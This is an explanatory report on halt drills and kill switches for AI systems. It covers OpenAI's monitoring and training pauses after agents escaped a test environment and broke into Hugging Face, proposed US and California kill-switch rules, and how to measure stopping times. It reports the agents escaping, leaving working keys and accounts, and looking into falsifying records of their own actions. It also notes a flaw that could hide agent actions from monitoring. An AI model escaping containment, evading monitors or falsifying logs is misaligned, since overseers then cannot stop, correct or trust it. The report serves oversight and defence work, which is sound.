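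OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. In August the company required it for all tests and reinforcement-learning runs that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. For Astra, its next major model, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

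### Stopping without a person

OpenAI writes in its technical report that it is also working on a system that ends a test if the people paged about a severe alert don't respond "within a short period of time". This resembles the leases that Candea and Fox proposed. Such a system can stop a test even when the right person is asleep, but only if the signal that ends the test works.

A second tool under development would let staff stop every test of a chosen kind across the company, such as all runs of ExploitGym or all agents of one type. In July, staff spent several days tracking down the remaining work. The tool would improve on that only if it covered obscure versions of a model, and the version found on 29 July would be a good test case.

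Automatic stops for customers came sooner. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that classifiers would stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra without waiting for a person. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be asked to review an action before the agent continues. If a customer's own software is using the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Each stop affects a single task, which makes it much easier to undo than a halt of the whole model.

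### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Even if staff had then taken as long to act as they did on 19 July, the first runs would have stopped about a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

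This estimate relies on hindsight. OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so it would be surprising if the expanded system missed it.

The 30-hour figure is also a little odd, because 30 hours before the first data theft was about 22:30 on 9 July, almost two days after agents had reached the internet. OpenAI was probably counting from a separate escape that night. Neither Business Today nor The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* mentions whether the replay flagged the earlier escape.

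According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders "time to interrupt the activity". They would have had enough time, but they would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the people on call decided not to. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on the 30-minute rule as much as on the monitoring.

A new incident provides better evidence. On Sunday 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than eleven and a half days, and this kind of case was new to the monitoring system. But the model was still training while staff investigated, and neither account gives the time at which the run stopped.

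The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

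### The pauses after July

Stopping the agents was only the first of several halts. OpenAI next restricted whole categories of research:

| What OpenAI stopped | What continued | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the incident: running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | A restricted way to run code returned "fairly quickly" | Separately for each workload, and many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August |
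| For two weeks: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | OpenAI gave no full list | By 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products | 28 August |
| From 20 September: training, tests and internal use of the most capable models with tools | OpenAI's accounts of the restart give no list | 1 October |

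OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18 without giving a start or end date. It wrote only that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so part of it may have fallen in July, although it is often dated to August because of the announcement. The pause did not cover all training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and tests were continuing at the time of the announcement, along with other research and product work.

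It is unclear whether the largest run had started before OpenAI held it back. The company called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it. This matters for judging a halt mechanism because stopping a run means interrupting thousands of machines and saving their work, while postponing one only requires not launching it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

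The restart was slow because OpenAI now required each workload to move to an environment with stronger isolation before resuming. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first, prioritizing the work most useful for preventing another incident. Facebook's runbooks, by contrast, restore services in order of dependency. An AI developer would need to combine the two approaches, because safety research can't resume before the systems it runs on.

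OpenAI wrote that the new security measures came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of leaving a large training run idle.

### The pause of September

The September pause lasted 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these and decided to train its most capable models without internet access. The models now practise on a stored copy of part of the web, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

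In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after the outage, having repaired the service but with little idea of what the agents had been doing. In September, it tested its repairs by attacking them before relying on them. This makes the 1 October restart much more convincing than the July one, although the public learned of it only on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

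The September pause had therefore ended well before December 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company pauses internal training when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI has held back and confirms that frontier training takes place without live internet access.

### No halt drill on record

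OpenAI's account of its response to the July incident mentions no earlier halt drill, and the plan of action that follows doesn't include a future one. The posts of 18 August and 1 September don't describe a drill either. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or its plans for repairs, so it provides no evidence on whether OpenAI had run or planned a drill.

OpenAI had some experience with real pauses. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), it reported that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Like the later pauses, this was a response to a problem, and OpenAI did not report how long the suspension took to carry out.

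The company now regularly tests other parts of its defences. Its agents keep trying to break out of the research environment, automated probes check whether controls work as intended, and the replay of the July attack tested the alarm. As OpenAI describes them, none of these exercises measures the time between an alert and the last agent stopping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A measured stopping time would be useful evidence in that documentation.

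This kind of halt is in one respect easier to drill than a failover at Netflix or Google, because no customer has to lose service. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect the availability of its products. A drill would mainly leave machines idle and lose some work. The organisers could start harmless agents in several research clusters, including one low-traffic copy that only they knew about. They would then page the on-call staff early on a Sunday and time how long it took to stop every agent. The hidden copy would test the kind of search that OpenAI did not finish until 29 July.

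## Who asks for AI halt drills and what developers have reported

Two American proposals from 2026 deal with AI halt mechanisms, but neither clearly requires developers to hold a drill like the one OpenAI could run in its research clusters. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require the largest developers to have a way of stopping their systems. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom directed state officials to study a similar requirement that would include regular outside checks that the switch works.

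A law can require any one of three things without the others: having a halt mechanism, using it in a drill, or letting outsiders check the result. The table also includes the stand-down drill, a test that buyers of AI agents could require.

| Proposal | Have a halt mechanism | Use it in a drill | Let outsiders check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required | Not required | Required only after a real shutdown order |
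| California's executive order, September | Officials must study a requirement | Not mentioned, though checks might involve one | Officials must study continuing checks |
| California's recommendations, November | Recommended | Developers would demonstrate that they can shut models down | Recommended |
| Stand-down drill | Assumed | Yes, with several agents at once | The buyer could do so |

### What the federal bill requires

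Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) traced it to the "brief scare" over OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the bill was drafted before the public knew about the break-in at Hugging Face.

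The bill applies to a company that offers an AI system as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The bill also covers companies that run a product containing such a system, so it could apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft when they offer Anthropic's models through their clouds, if they earn enough from those models.

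Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules that require these companies to be able to:

1. stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce answers
2. cut off users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers dangerous
4. shut the system down.

The list usefully separates stopping inference from cutting off access. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 in June while the underlying model almost certainly kept running, which would have met only one of these requirements. The bill doesn't define what shutting a system down adds to the other actions. Shutting down could also mean stopping training and background work, but the department would have to settle that in its rules.

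The department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, giving it less computing power or disabling one of its abilities. Another option is to move whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Such controls might have spared Anthropic from choosing between cutting off all users and none. TechRepublic noted that a sudden shutdown could interrupt customers' businesses unless they had a second model ready to take over. A halt at the developer would then trigger failovers at its customers, who would need to practise them too.

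### An order to stop

The department could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
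- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, and tell users as far as it could. It would then confirm to the department that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, monitoring data, an inspection or other forensic work.

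That check would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when staff reported that a whole family of models had been shut down while one version was still in use. An inspector might not have found the remaining version sooner, but OpenAI would have had to show how it knew that none was left. The bill sets no limit in minutes or hours for the halt itself, so a company could not tell from it how fast its mechanism had to be.

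A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is much clearer than the export-control letter Anthropic received in June, whose legality is still in dispute. Clear authority could shorten the argument before a halt, though somebody at the company would still have to instruct the engineers.

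The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either maximum fine would exceed that revenue. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would lose more each day by shutting it down than by paying the highest fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

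### The June and July cases under the bill

The bill would probably not have applied to the problem with Fable 5. Researchers had found a way around its safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, escaped control or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The government would still have needed export law or some other power to order the withdrawal.

The July incident with OpenAI's agents is a closer fit, but OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover it. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the department could intervene in a loss-of-control scenario, which seems to describe the incident. However, the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke out while taking a structured test, ExploitGym.

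The government would have had a good reply, that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. Still, it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an attack. The research model behind most of the activity would also have had to pass the $100 million threshold.

The exception for testing makes sense for halt drills. Suppose a developer tells 100 of its agents to stop as an exercise and three carry on. The exercise would probably count as structured testing, so the developer wouldn't have to report it as a covered incident. It could run difficult drills without worrying that every failure would bring in the government. But the department might never hear about a switch that failed.

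### Why a duty to have a switch is not enough

Cloudflare had a kill switch in December 2025 and would have met a requirement to have one, but using the switch broke websites. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but does not require them to show that it works before the department orders a real shutdown.

The department could fill some of the gap. It could investigate a company and demand documents at any time, and it might interpret "maintain" to include testing when it writes the rules. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could recommend drills. The rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law and the standards after 180, so companies might have to build their mechanisms three months before the standards are published.

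Under a clause about repairs, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that learns from a drill that its stop order never reaches one region can fix the fault without a fine, which is a good reason to hold the drill. But the 30 days begin only when the company discovers the defect, and a company that never tests its switch may not discover one until an emergency. The clause also applies to the emergency provisions. Read literally, it might excuse a company whose switch failed during a real order, as long as the company fixed it within 30 days.

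A fixed testing schedule would remove most of this problem, because the company would find defects before it needed the switch. Requiring the company to send the results to the department would also help. The public might not see them, since the bill exempts from freedom-of-information requests any nonpublic information that companies submit.

In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter of the bill points out that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down, and says the bill "closes that gap". It would close only part of the gap, because it would guarantee only that a company had built a switch or told the government it had. Another supporter argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. That seems plausible, but a careful customer would want to see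 the switch work.

Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that he wanted the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the time. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends, a member will have to introduce it again.

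Other members of Congress have focused on outside checks. Reuters reported that six House members had proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit. Senator Mark Warner wanted the National Security Agency to test such models before release. Both ideas concern how safe a model is, though an auditor already inside a company could also measure how long it takes to halt a model.

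### California and continuing checks

Newsom's executive order came closer to asking for drills. It gave state officials until 16 November to report on whether certain legal changes would be feasible and effective. One would require a kill switch for frontier (the most advanced) models and have an independent verification organisation confirm "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Another would place such organisations inside the developers' labs for periodic audits.

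The demand for continuing checks suits software that changes constantly. If a developer adds a cloud provider or a new research cluster in March, a successful test in February doesn't show that the stop order will reach the new machines. An auditor working on site could also watch a surprise drill on a Sunday morning, which would be difficult for one who visits by appointment.

Newsom published the recommendations resulting from the order on 18 November. The order itself did not require anyone to install a kill switch, but one recommendation is that developers of large AI systems must demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment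 protocols" for shutting models down.

Much depends on what "demonstrate" and "verified" would mean in a law. A developer could demonstrate a switch by showing an auditor the button, by stopping a test copy, or by stopping a live model and letting the auditor check for anything left running. Verifying a protocol could mean just reading it. Google's first DiRT exercise showed that staff may not find a written emergency plan, so a law that accepted a document as proof would miss some of the most common failures.

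The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio reported that this would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. OpenAI did not refuse to contain its agents in July, but it took eleven and a half days to notice that they had reached the internet. A government that relied on the company for information would not have known any sooner.

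Another recommendation would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days, the limit in the federal bill, to 48 hours. Officials would then be more likely to hear about an incident while it can still be stopped, but this too helps only after someone has detected the incident.

The recommendations cover the question of who does the checking more fully than the federal bill does. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, rather than letting companies choose their own. In a halt drill, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to soften a report that the switch failed.

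None of this was law at the beginning of December. California's legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign or veto them. Even if legislators moved quickly, the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, so checks by those certified under that scheme might have to wait until then.

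### A drill reported by Z.ai

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology, sent a survey to the eight AI companies it rated in its 2025 safety index. One of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered that it had held at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the previous 12 months.

Because of the slash, that phrase could describe anything from stopping a model that was serving customers to acting out an emergency on a test copy. The index gives no date, scope or result, and the company is the only source for the claim.

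Z.ai also reported that it could return a model to its previous version worldwide within 12 hours. That is closer to a failover than to a halt, because users still get answers from the older model. This is useful if the older version is safe, but 12 hours is a long time in a serious emergency. The chatbot that gives 900 answers a second would give almost 39 million more in that time. Z.ai also lets people download many of its models, and it can't recall those copies.

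Z.ai also reported a written emergency plan that sets out when to act, names an incident commander and keeps staff on duty around the clock. These arrangements address causes of delay at other developers. Anthropic's chief executive was hard to reach for the first hour or so on 12 June, and OpenAI's alerts kept arriving at weekends. A surprise drill would show whether Z.ai's incident commander can be reached.

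The index's entries for the other seven companies deal with something else, namely whether each had published a plan for keeping control of a model that works against its developer:

| Company | What the index found in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public control plan, but a promise to explain how it had reduced such risks once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers |
| OpenAI | No public control plan, but a list of possible safeguards, including human approval of agents' actions and logs that nobody can edit |
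| Google DeepMind | An early sketch, based on automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No public control plan |

A company can hold drills without publishing a control plan, so these entries don't show that the seven had never held a drill. They also predate the events of 2026. OpenAI's list did cover one problem that came up later, since METR found in August that the company's agents had looked into falsifying the records of their own actions. Logs that nobody can edit would help staff confirm a halt, provided that someone had already tested that protection by trying to edit them.

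Z.ai could have answered "yes" to the survey's question after an exercise that stopped nothing. Companies could give much more informative answers if asked when they last stopped a live model, how long it took for every copy to stop, and who outside the company checked.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill for organisations that use AI agents, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. Staff tell the agents to stop, then check that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. Under the proposal, agents should get no access to the organisation's systems until they have passed the drill.

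According to the article, the test must involve agents working as a team because of OpenAI's experience in July, when agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other joined in one attack. Testing each agent alone would have shown little about what they could do together.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model proposes actions, and the harness determines whether the agent can carry them out. A reply from the model that it has stopped is therefore little assurance if the harness still lets it use its tools.

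The article mentions agents that search maintenance records, prepare orders and change settings. A drill for a team of three such agents at a power company might go like this:

1. The agents start a joint task in a test copy of the company's systems. One looks for worn parts in the maintenance records, another prepares orders for replacements, and the third adjusts the settings of the machines concerned.
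2. Halfway through, staff order all three to stand down.
3. Staff try every key and account the agents held, including any the agents created for themselves, to confirm that none still works.
4. They look for activity that continues without the agents, such as an order waiting to be sent at midnight or a message asking another agent to finish the job.
5. They wait and check again.

The third and fourth steps would have been useful to OpenAI, whose agents left behind accounts and working keys.

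The proposal combines two things that are worth testing separately: whether the agents obey an order to stop, and whether the company can stop them if they don't. If staff cancel the agents' access keys as they give the order, every agent will stop and nobody will learn which ones would have obeyed. The company could run the drill twice, first giving only the order and then only cutting off access. The second result deserves more weight, because an agent that obeys in a drill might behave differently in a situation its developer did not foresee.

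Buyers can require AI halt drills without waiting for Congress or California to do so. A defence ministry, for example, can write a drill into a contract and refuse to connect the agents until it has watched one succeed. But a buyer can test only the agents in its own systems, much as Amazon's customers can test only their own part of the cloud. It can cancel the keys it issued, but it cannot find out whether the developer could stop every other copy of the same model.

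## Could a halt be exercised like a failover?

Only an AI model's developer, together with the cloud providers that run it, can test whether every copy stops. They could stop one agent, one cluster of machines or one region about as routinely as Facebook moves traffic out of a data centre. Routinely stopping a model for all its users would be much harder, because every drill would interrupt the service.

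### The drills and the two halts compared

The table sets eight kinds of drill beside the two real halts of 2026.

| Case | What stopped | Share affected | Notice | How often | Known harm | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, Chaos Monkey | Single instances | Tiny | None, but only in working hours | Weekdays | No figures | Loss of a zone |
| Netflix, Chaos Kong | One region's traffic | One region of three | Not published | Monthly | No figures | Sudden loss, since users move in stages |
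| Google, DiRT | Parts of live systems, up to a data centre | Varies | Often none | Yearly | Accidental outages, some lost revenue | The flood of staff questions after Hurricane Sandy |
| Amazon, early game days | One data centre's power | One data centre | Months, but not the place or exact time | No figures | No figures | Not published |
| Facebook, drain tests | One data centre's traffic | One data centre | Signs at headquarters before early drills | Several a week | Over five hours of errors in one test | Loss of the network linking all data centres |
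| Meta, power cuts | One region's electricity | One region | No traffic moved first | No figures | No figures | Regions with live users |
| Cloudflare, cut test of 2024 | One data centre | One main site of three | Not published | Once before the real failure | None reported | A few services that needed manual repair |
| Dropbox, 2021 | The main site's network | Three data centres | Traffic moved first | Once | Problems in some internal services | Sudden loss of the newest data |
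| Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to two models | All their users | No warning on record | Once | No count of failed customer systems | The underlying model, which almost certainly kept running |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents and a family of research models | Internal research | None | Once | Delayed research | One version, for about six days |

How often a company drills depends on more than its size. Facebook emptied whole data centres several times a week because it had automated the work and had spare capacity elsewhere for the traffic. Automation also helped Dropbox move from quarterly to monthly failovers. An AI developer can automate a halt in the same way, but spare capacity won't help because a halted model must not run elsewhere.

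Several companies have had a failure one level above the largest thing they had tested. Netflix had killed single instances before it lost a zone. Facebook had emptied single data centres before it lost the network that connects them all. Cloudflare had switched off part of a building before it lost the whole building. Part of this pattern comes from reporting, because smaller failures that a company survives rarely make the news. It is still a good reason to test the highest level at least occasionally. There is no public record that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so before 2026.

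### Whether drills prevent outages

Finding out whether drills prevent outages would require comparing the number of outages at companies that drill with the number at similar companies that don't. Public evidence of that kind is hard to find. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of people who build and run software, comes closest. Only 40% of respondents tested disaster recovery on production systems at least once a year. Organisations that ran disaster-recovery tests were more likely to have high availability.

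The survey also grouped respondents by how well they deliver software. These are the shares in the lowest and highest groups that used each kind of test:

| Kind of test | Low performers | "Elite" performers |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 35% | 30% |
| Failover of an application | 25% | 49% |
| Failover of infrastructure, such as a data centre | 27% | 38% |
| Disrupting a realistic test system | 18% | 29% |
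| Disrupting production | 18% | 13% |
| Automated, continuing disruption of production | 9% | 9% |

Elite performers were about twice as likely as low performers to practise application failover, but no more likely to run tests that disrupt production. The gap between 13% and 18% may just be chance. The survey therefore gives some support to ordinary failover practice and none to chaos engineering in production.

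Even the evidence that failover drills improve reliability is weak. A company with money and good engineers can afford both drills and reliable systems, so the drills need not be the cause. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that staff responded to statements about their main service, such as whether they knew its availability in the most recent period, and nobody counted outages. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) call their report an independent view, but they published it with Google Cloud, which sells cloud services.

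The survey also found, more usefully for planning, that organisations that fixed the problems their exercises exposed were 1.4 times as likely to be elite performers. Krishnan had made the same point about Google's tests.

Reviews of the field don't fill the gap. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 articles and web pages by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. Only 16 of the 50 discussed running experiments in production as central to the practice, although doing so is one of Netflix's four principles. Several writers preferred to use test copies because they thought production too risky.

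*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (2024) covers 96 academic and practitioner sources. It groups the benefits those sources claim but gives no outage counts to support them. It links 20 sources to how well the tests scale, but only four to whether they produce meaningful findings. One measure of meaningful findings is the number of unknown faults the tests reveal.

Monperrus argued in 2017 that anyone who injects faults into production must weigh the reliability lost during the tests against the reliability gained from repairs. He considered measuring that balance the central task. None of the companies in the first table has published both the loss and the gain.

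Fault injection can produce hard numbers if someone records the results. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 failures in AI training jobs to test a tool that finds faulty servers. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. Meta was testing its own tool, but it published the number of trials and misses. A company could report the same figures for its halt drills.

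Nearly all the evidence on drills comes from the companies that run them. Their accounts are quite good evidence that drills find faults, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but much weaker evidence that drills reduce outages. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Cloudflare's two power failures in the same building, and even there the repairs could explain most of the improvement.

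A halt drill depends less than a failover drill on the missing evidence that drills prevent outages. A company needs years to tell whether its failover drills have reduced outages, but a halt drill directly measures what the developer wants to know, which is how long it takes to turn everything off. It is unclear whether a real emergency would go the same way.

### A halt drill in five levels

In the sample that Fossati and colleagues studied, 35 of the 50 sources discussed limiting the harm from experiments, and 21 recommended starting small and adding complexity gradually. A halt drill could follow the same advice. At every level, staff would measure:

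1. the time from the order until the last process has ended
2. the number of actions the system completes after the order, such as emails sent or files changed
3. the number of its keys and accounts that still work when staff try them.

The slowest process determines the stopping time. Suppose staff tell 100 agents to stop. Ninety-seven stop after five seconds, two after 40 seconds and one after 11 minutes. The average is about 12 seconds, but the halt took 11 minutes, and the last agent could have done a lot of damage by then.

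The levels might look like this for the chatbot's operator:

| Level | What staff stop | What needs most care to measure | Limit on harm | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | An agent halfway through a task, with another action due later | Actions completed after the order | Test accounts only | The agent finishes the task without repeating a step |
| One cluster | Hundreds of agents, plus a copy that only the organisers know about | Time until the hidden copy stops | No customer traffic | New copies work with new keys, and the old keys still fail |
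| One region | Everything in Ireland, after its users have moved | Keys that still open systems in other regions | End the drill if errors rise in Virginia or Oregon | Ireland starts from nothing, then takes its users back in stages |
| One model everywhere | Every copy, including those at other cloud providers | Time of the last answer from any provider | Ten minutes at an announced time, with an older model available | The service copes when all users return together |
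| A training run | All the chips working on it | Chips that are still computing | A fresh saved copy first, and one hour at most | Training continues from the saved copy with no unexplained change in results |

Staff would set targets beforehand. For the Ireland drill, these might be that the last process ends within two minutes, no actions occur after the order, and no keys still work. Missing a target would count as a failure even if nobody outside the company noticed.

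The limits on harm would need some changes for a halt drill. An alarm set as in Netflix's and Amazon's tools would end the drill as soon as the service stopped, even though stopping it is the purpose of the drill. The alarm should monitor whatever is meant to keep running, such as the other regions or the developer's other models. A time limit would restrict the harm from the halt itself.

Going from halting one region to halting the whole world is a large step, so a developer could first halt the model for 1% of its users. Borrowing from Netflix's ChAP, the developer could send those users to a few separate machines in every region, then stop all of those machines with a single order. Blocking the users' requests instead would test very little, because the same machines would go on serving the other 99%. Stopping the separate machines would test a worldwide order while affecting only 1%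 of users, but it would not show how the control plane performs when every machine stops at once.

The organisers would probably announce the first drills at each level. Once those work, they could hold some without warning, including a few on Sundays, when several of OpenAI's alerts arrived.

### Stopping a training run

Stopping a training run harms no customers, so a developer could drill this level before it tries halting a model everywhere. Large runs also often stop by accident. Salpekar and colleagues report that with about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. Usually all the chips must work in step, so one failure stops the whole run for up to ten minutes, which can leave only 44% of the time for training.

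Meta's remedy is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand, called replicas. Each replica trains on its own share of the data, and the replicas regularly combine their results. If a chip fails, only its replica restarts, and it fetches the current state of the model from the chips that kept working. This cuts the stall from ten minutes to three and raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%.

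The same design makes a halt harder in two ways. A run that can lose a replica and keep going will also keep going if a halt misses one. Once every replica has stopped, no working one is left to copy from, so the run probably has to go back to the last copy on disk.

How much work a sudden stop loses depends on how often the run saves a copy. *PHOENIX* (2026) notes that runs of this size commonly save every 100 steps, and that each step takes about 20 seconds. A stop would lose at most about 33 minutes of work, and about half that on average. If staff save a copy just before the drill, they lose almost nothing, but they learn less about an emergency in which nobody has time to save.

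The restart needs to be tested at full size, because a drill on a small run would greatly underestimate the restart time. Setting up the connections between GPUs took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes.

### What the drills would cost

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the cost of stopping a service. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) notes a steep rise within one month and a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply, so the figure could soon be out of date.

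A year has 8,760 hours, so $81 billion a year is about $9.2 million an hour. For training, the cost is the number of chips times the hourly price per chip times the hours lost. The $3 an hour in the last row is an assumption.

| Drill | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for ten minutes | $9.2 million × 1/6 × 1% | About $15,400 |
| All users for ten minutes | $9.2 million × 1/6 | About $1.5 million |
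| All users for one hour | $9.2 million × 1 | About $9.2 million |
| A training run for one hour | 100,000 chips × $3 × 1 hour | $300,000 |

Running twelve of the 1% drills a year would cost about $185,000. A full ten-minute stop would cost about 0.002% of annual revenue. Both estimates are probably too high, because subscribers pay by the month and many customers would send their requests a little later. The estimates also cover all of Anthropic's products, whereas a drill would normally stop only one model.

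Customers' losses could be far larger. Fossati and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which a quarter of respondents put the cost of an hour of server downtime at $301,000 to $400,000. If 1,000 customers each lost $300,000 an hour because they could not work without the model, a ten-minute stop would cost them $50 million in total, more than thirty times what it would cost the developer. Few customers would stop work completely, but a developer deciding whether to run a full drill should still consider their losses as well as its own revenue.

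The hour assumed for the training run is realistic. At Meta's scale it would cover 33 minutes of lost work, a ten-minute restart and 17 minutes with everything off. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, found that 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work. At $3 per GPU-hour, the average stop cost about $1,500. A developer could practise halts many times on a cluster of that size before stopping a run with 100,000 chips.

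None of this includes the cost of staff. Google's yearly exercise takes hundreds of people several days, and their time may well cost more than the idle machines in a small halt drill. The first drills would be the most expensive, since Netflix and Dropbox both needed far fewer people after they automated theirs.

### How much a run of successes proves

A developer that completes 12 monthly drills without a failure might feel confident, but 12 successes prove surprisingly little. Suppose the halt mechanism fails with probability *p* each time, and each drill is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then

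*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One drill |
| 12 | 22% | A year of monthly drills |
| 52 | 5.6% | A year of weekly drills |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years of monthly drills, or ten months of daily ones |

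A mechanism that fails 22% of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about one time in 20. The true failure rate may be much lower, but it would take more drills to show that.

To reach 300 drills, a developer needs them to be automatic and cause little disruption, which in practice means stopping single agents and small clusters. Meta's 1,500 deliberate failures show that this many drills are feasible at that scale. Nobody will take a model away from all its users 300 times, so confidence in a worldwide halt order will have to come mostly from testing its parts.

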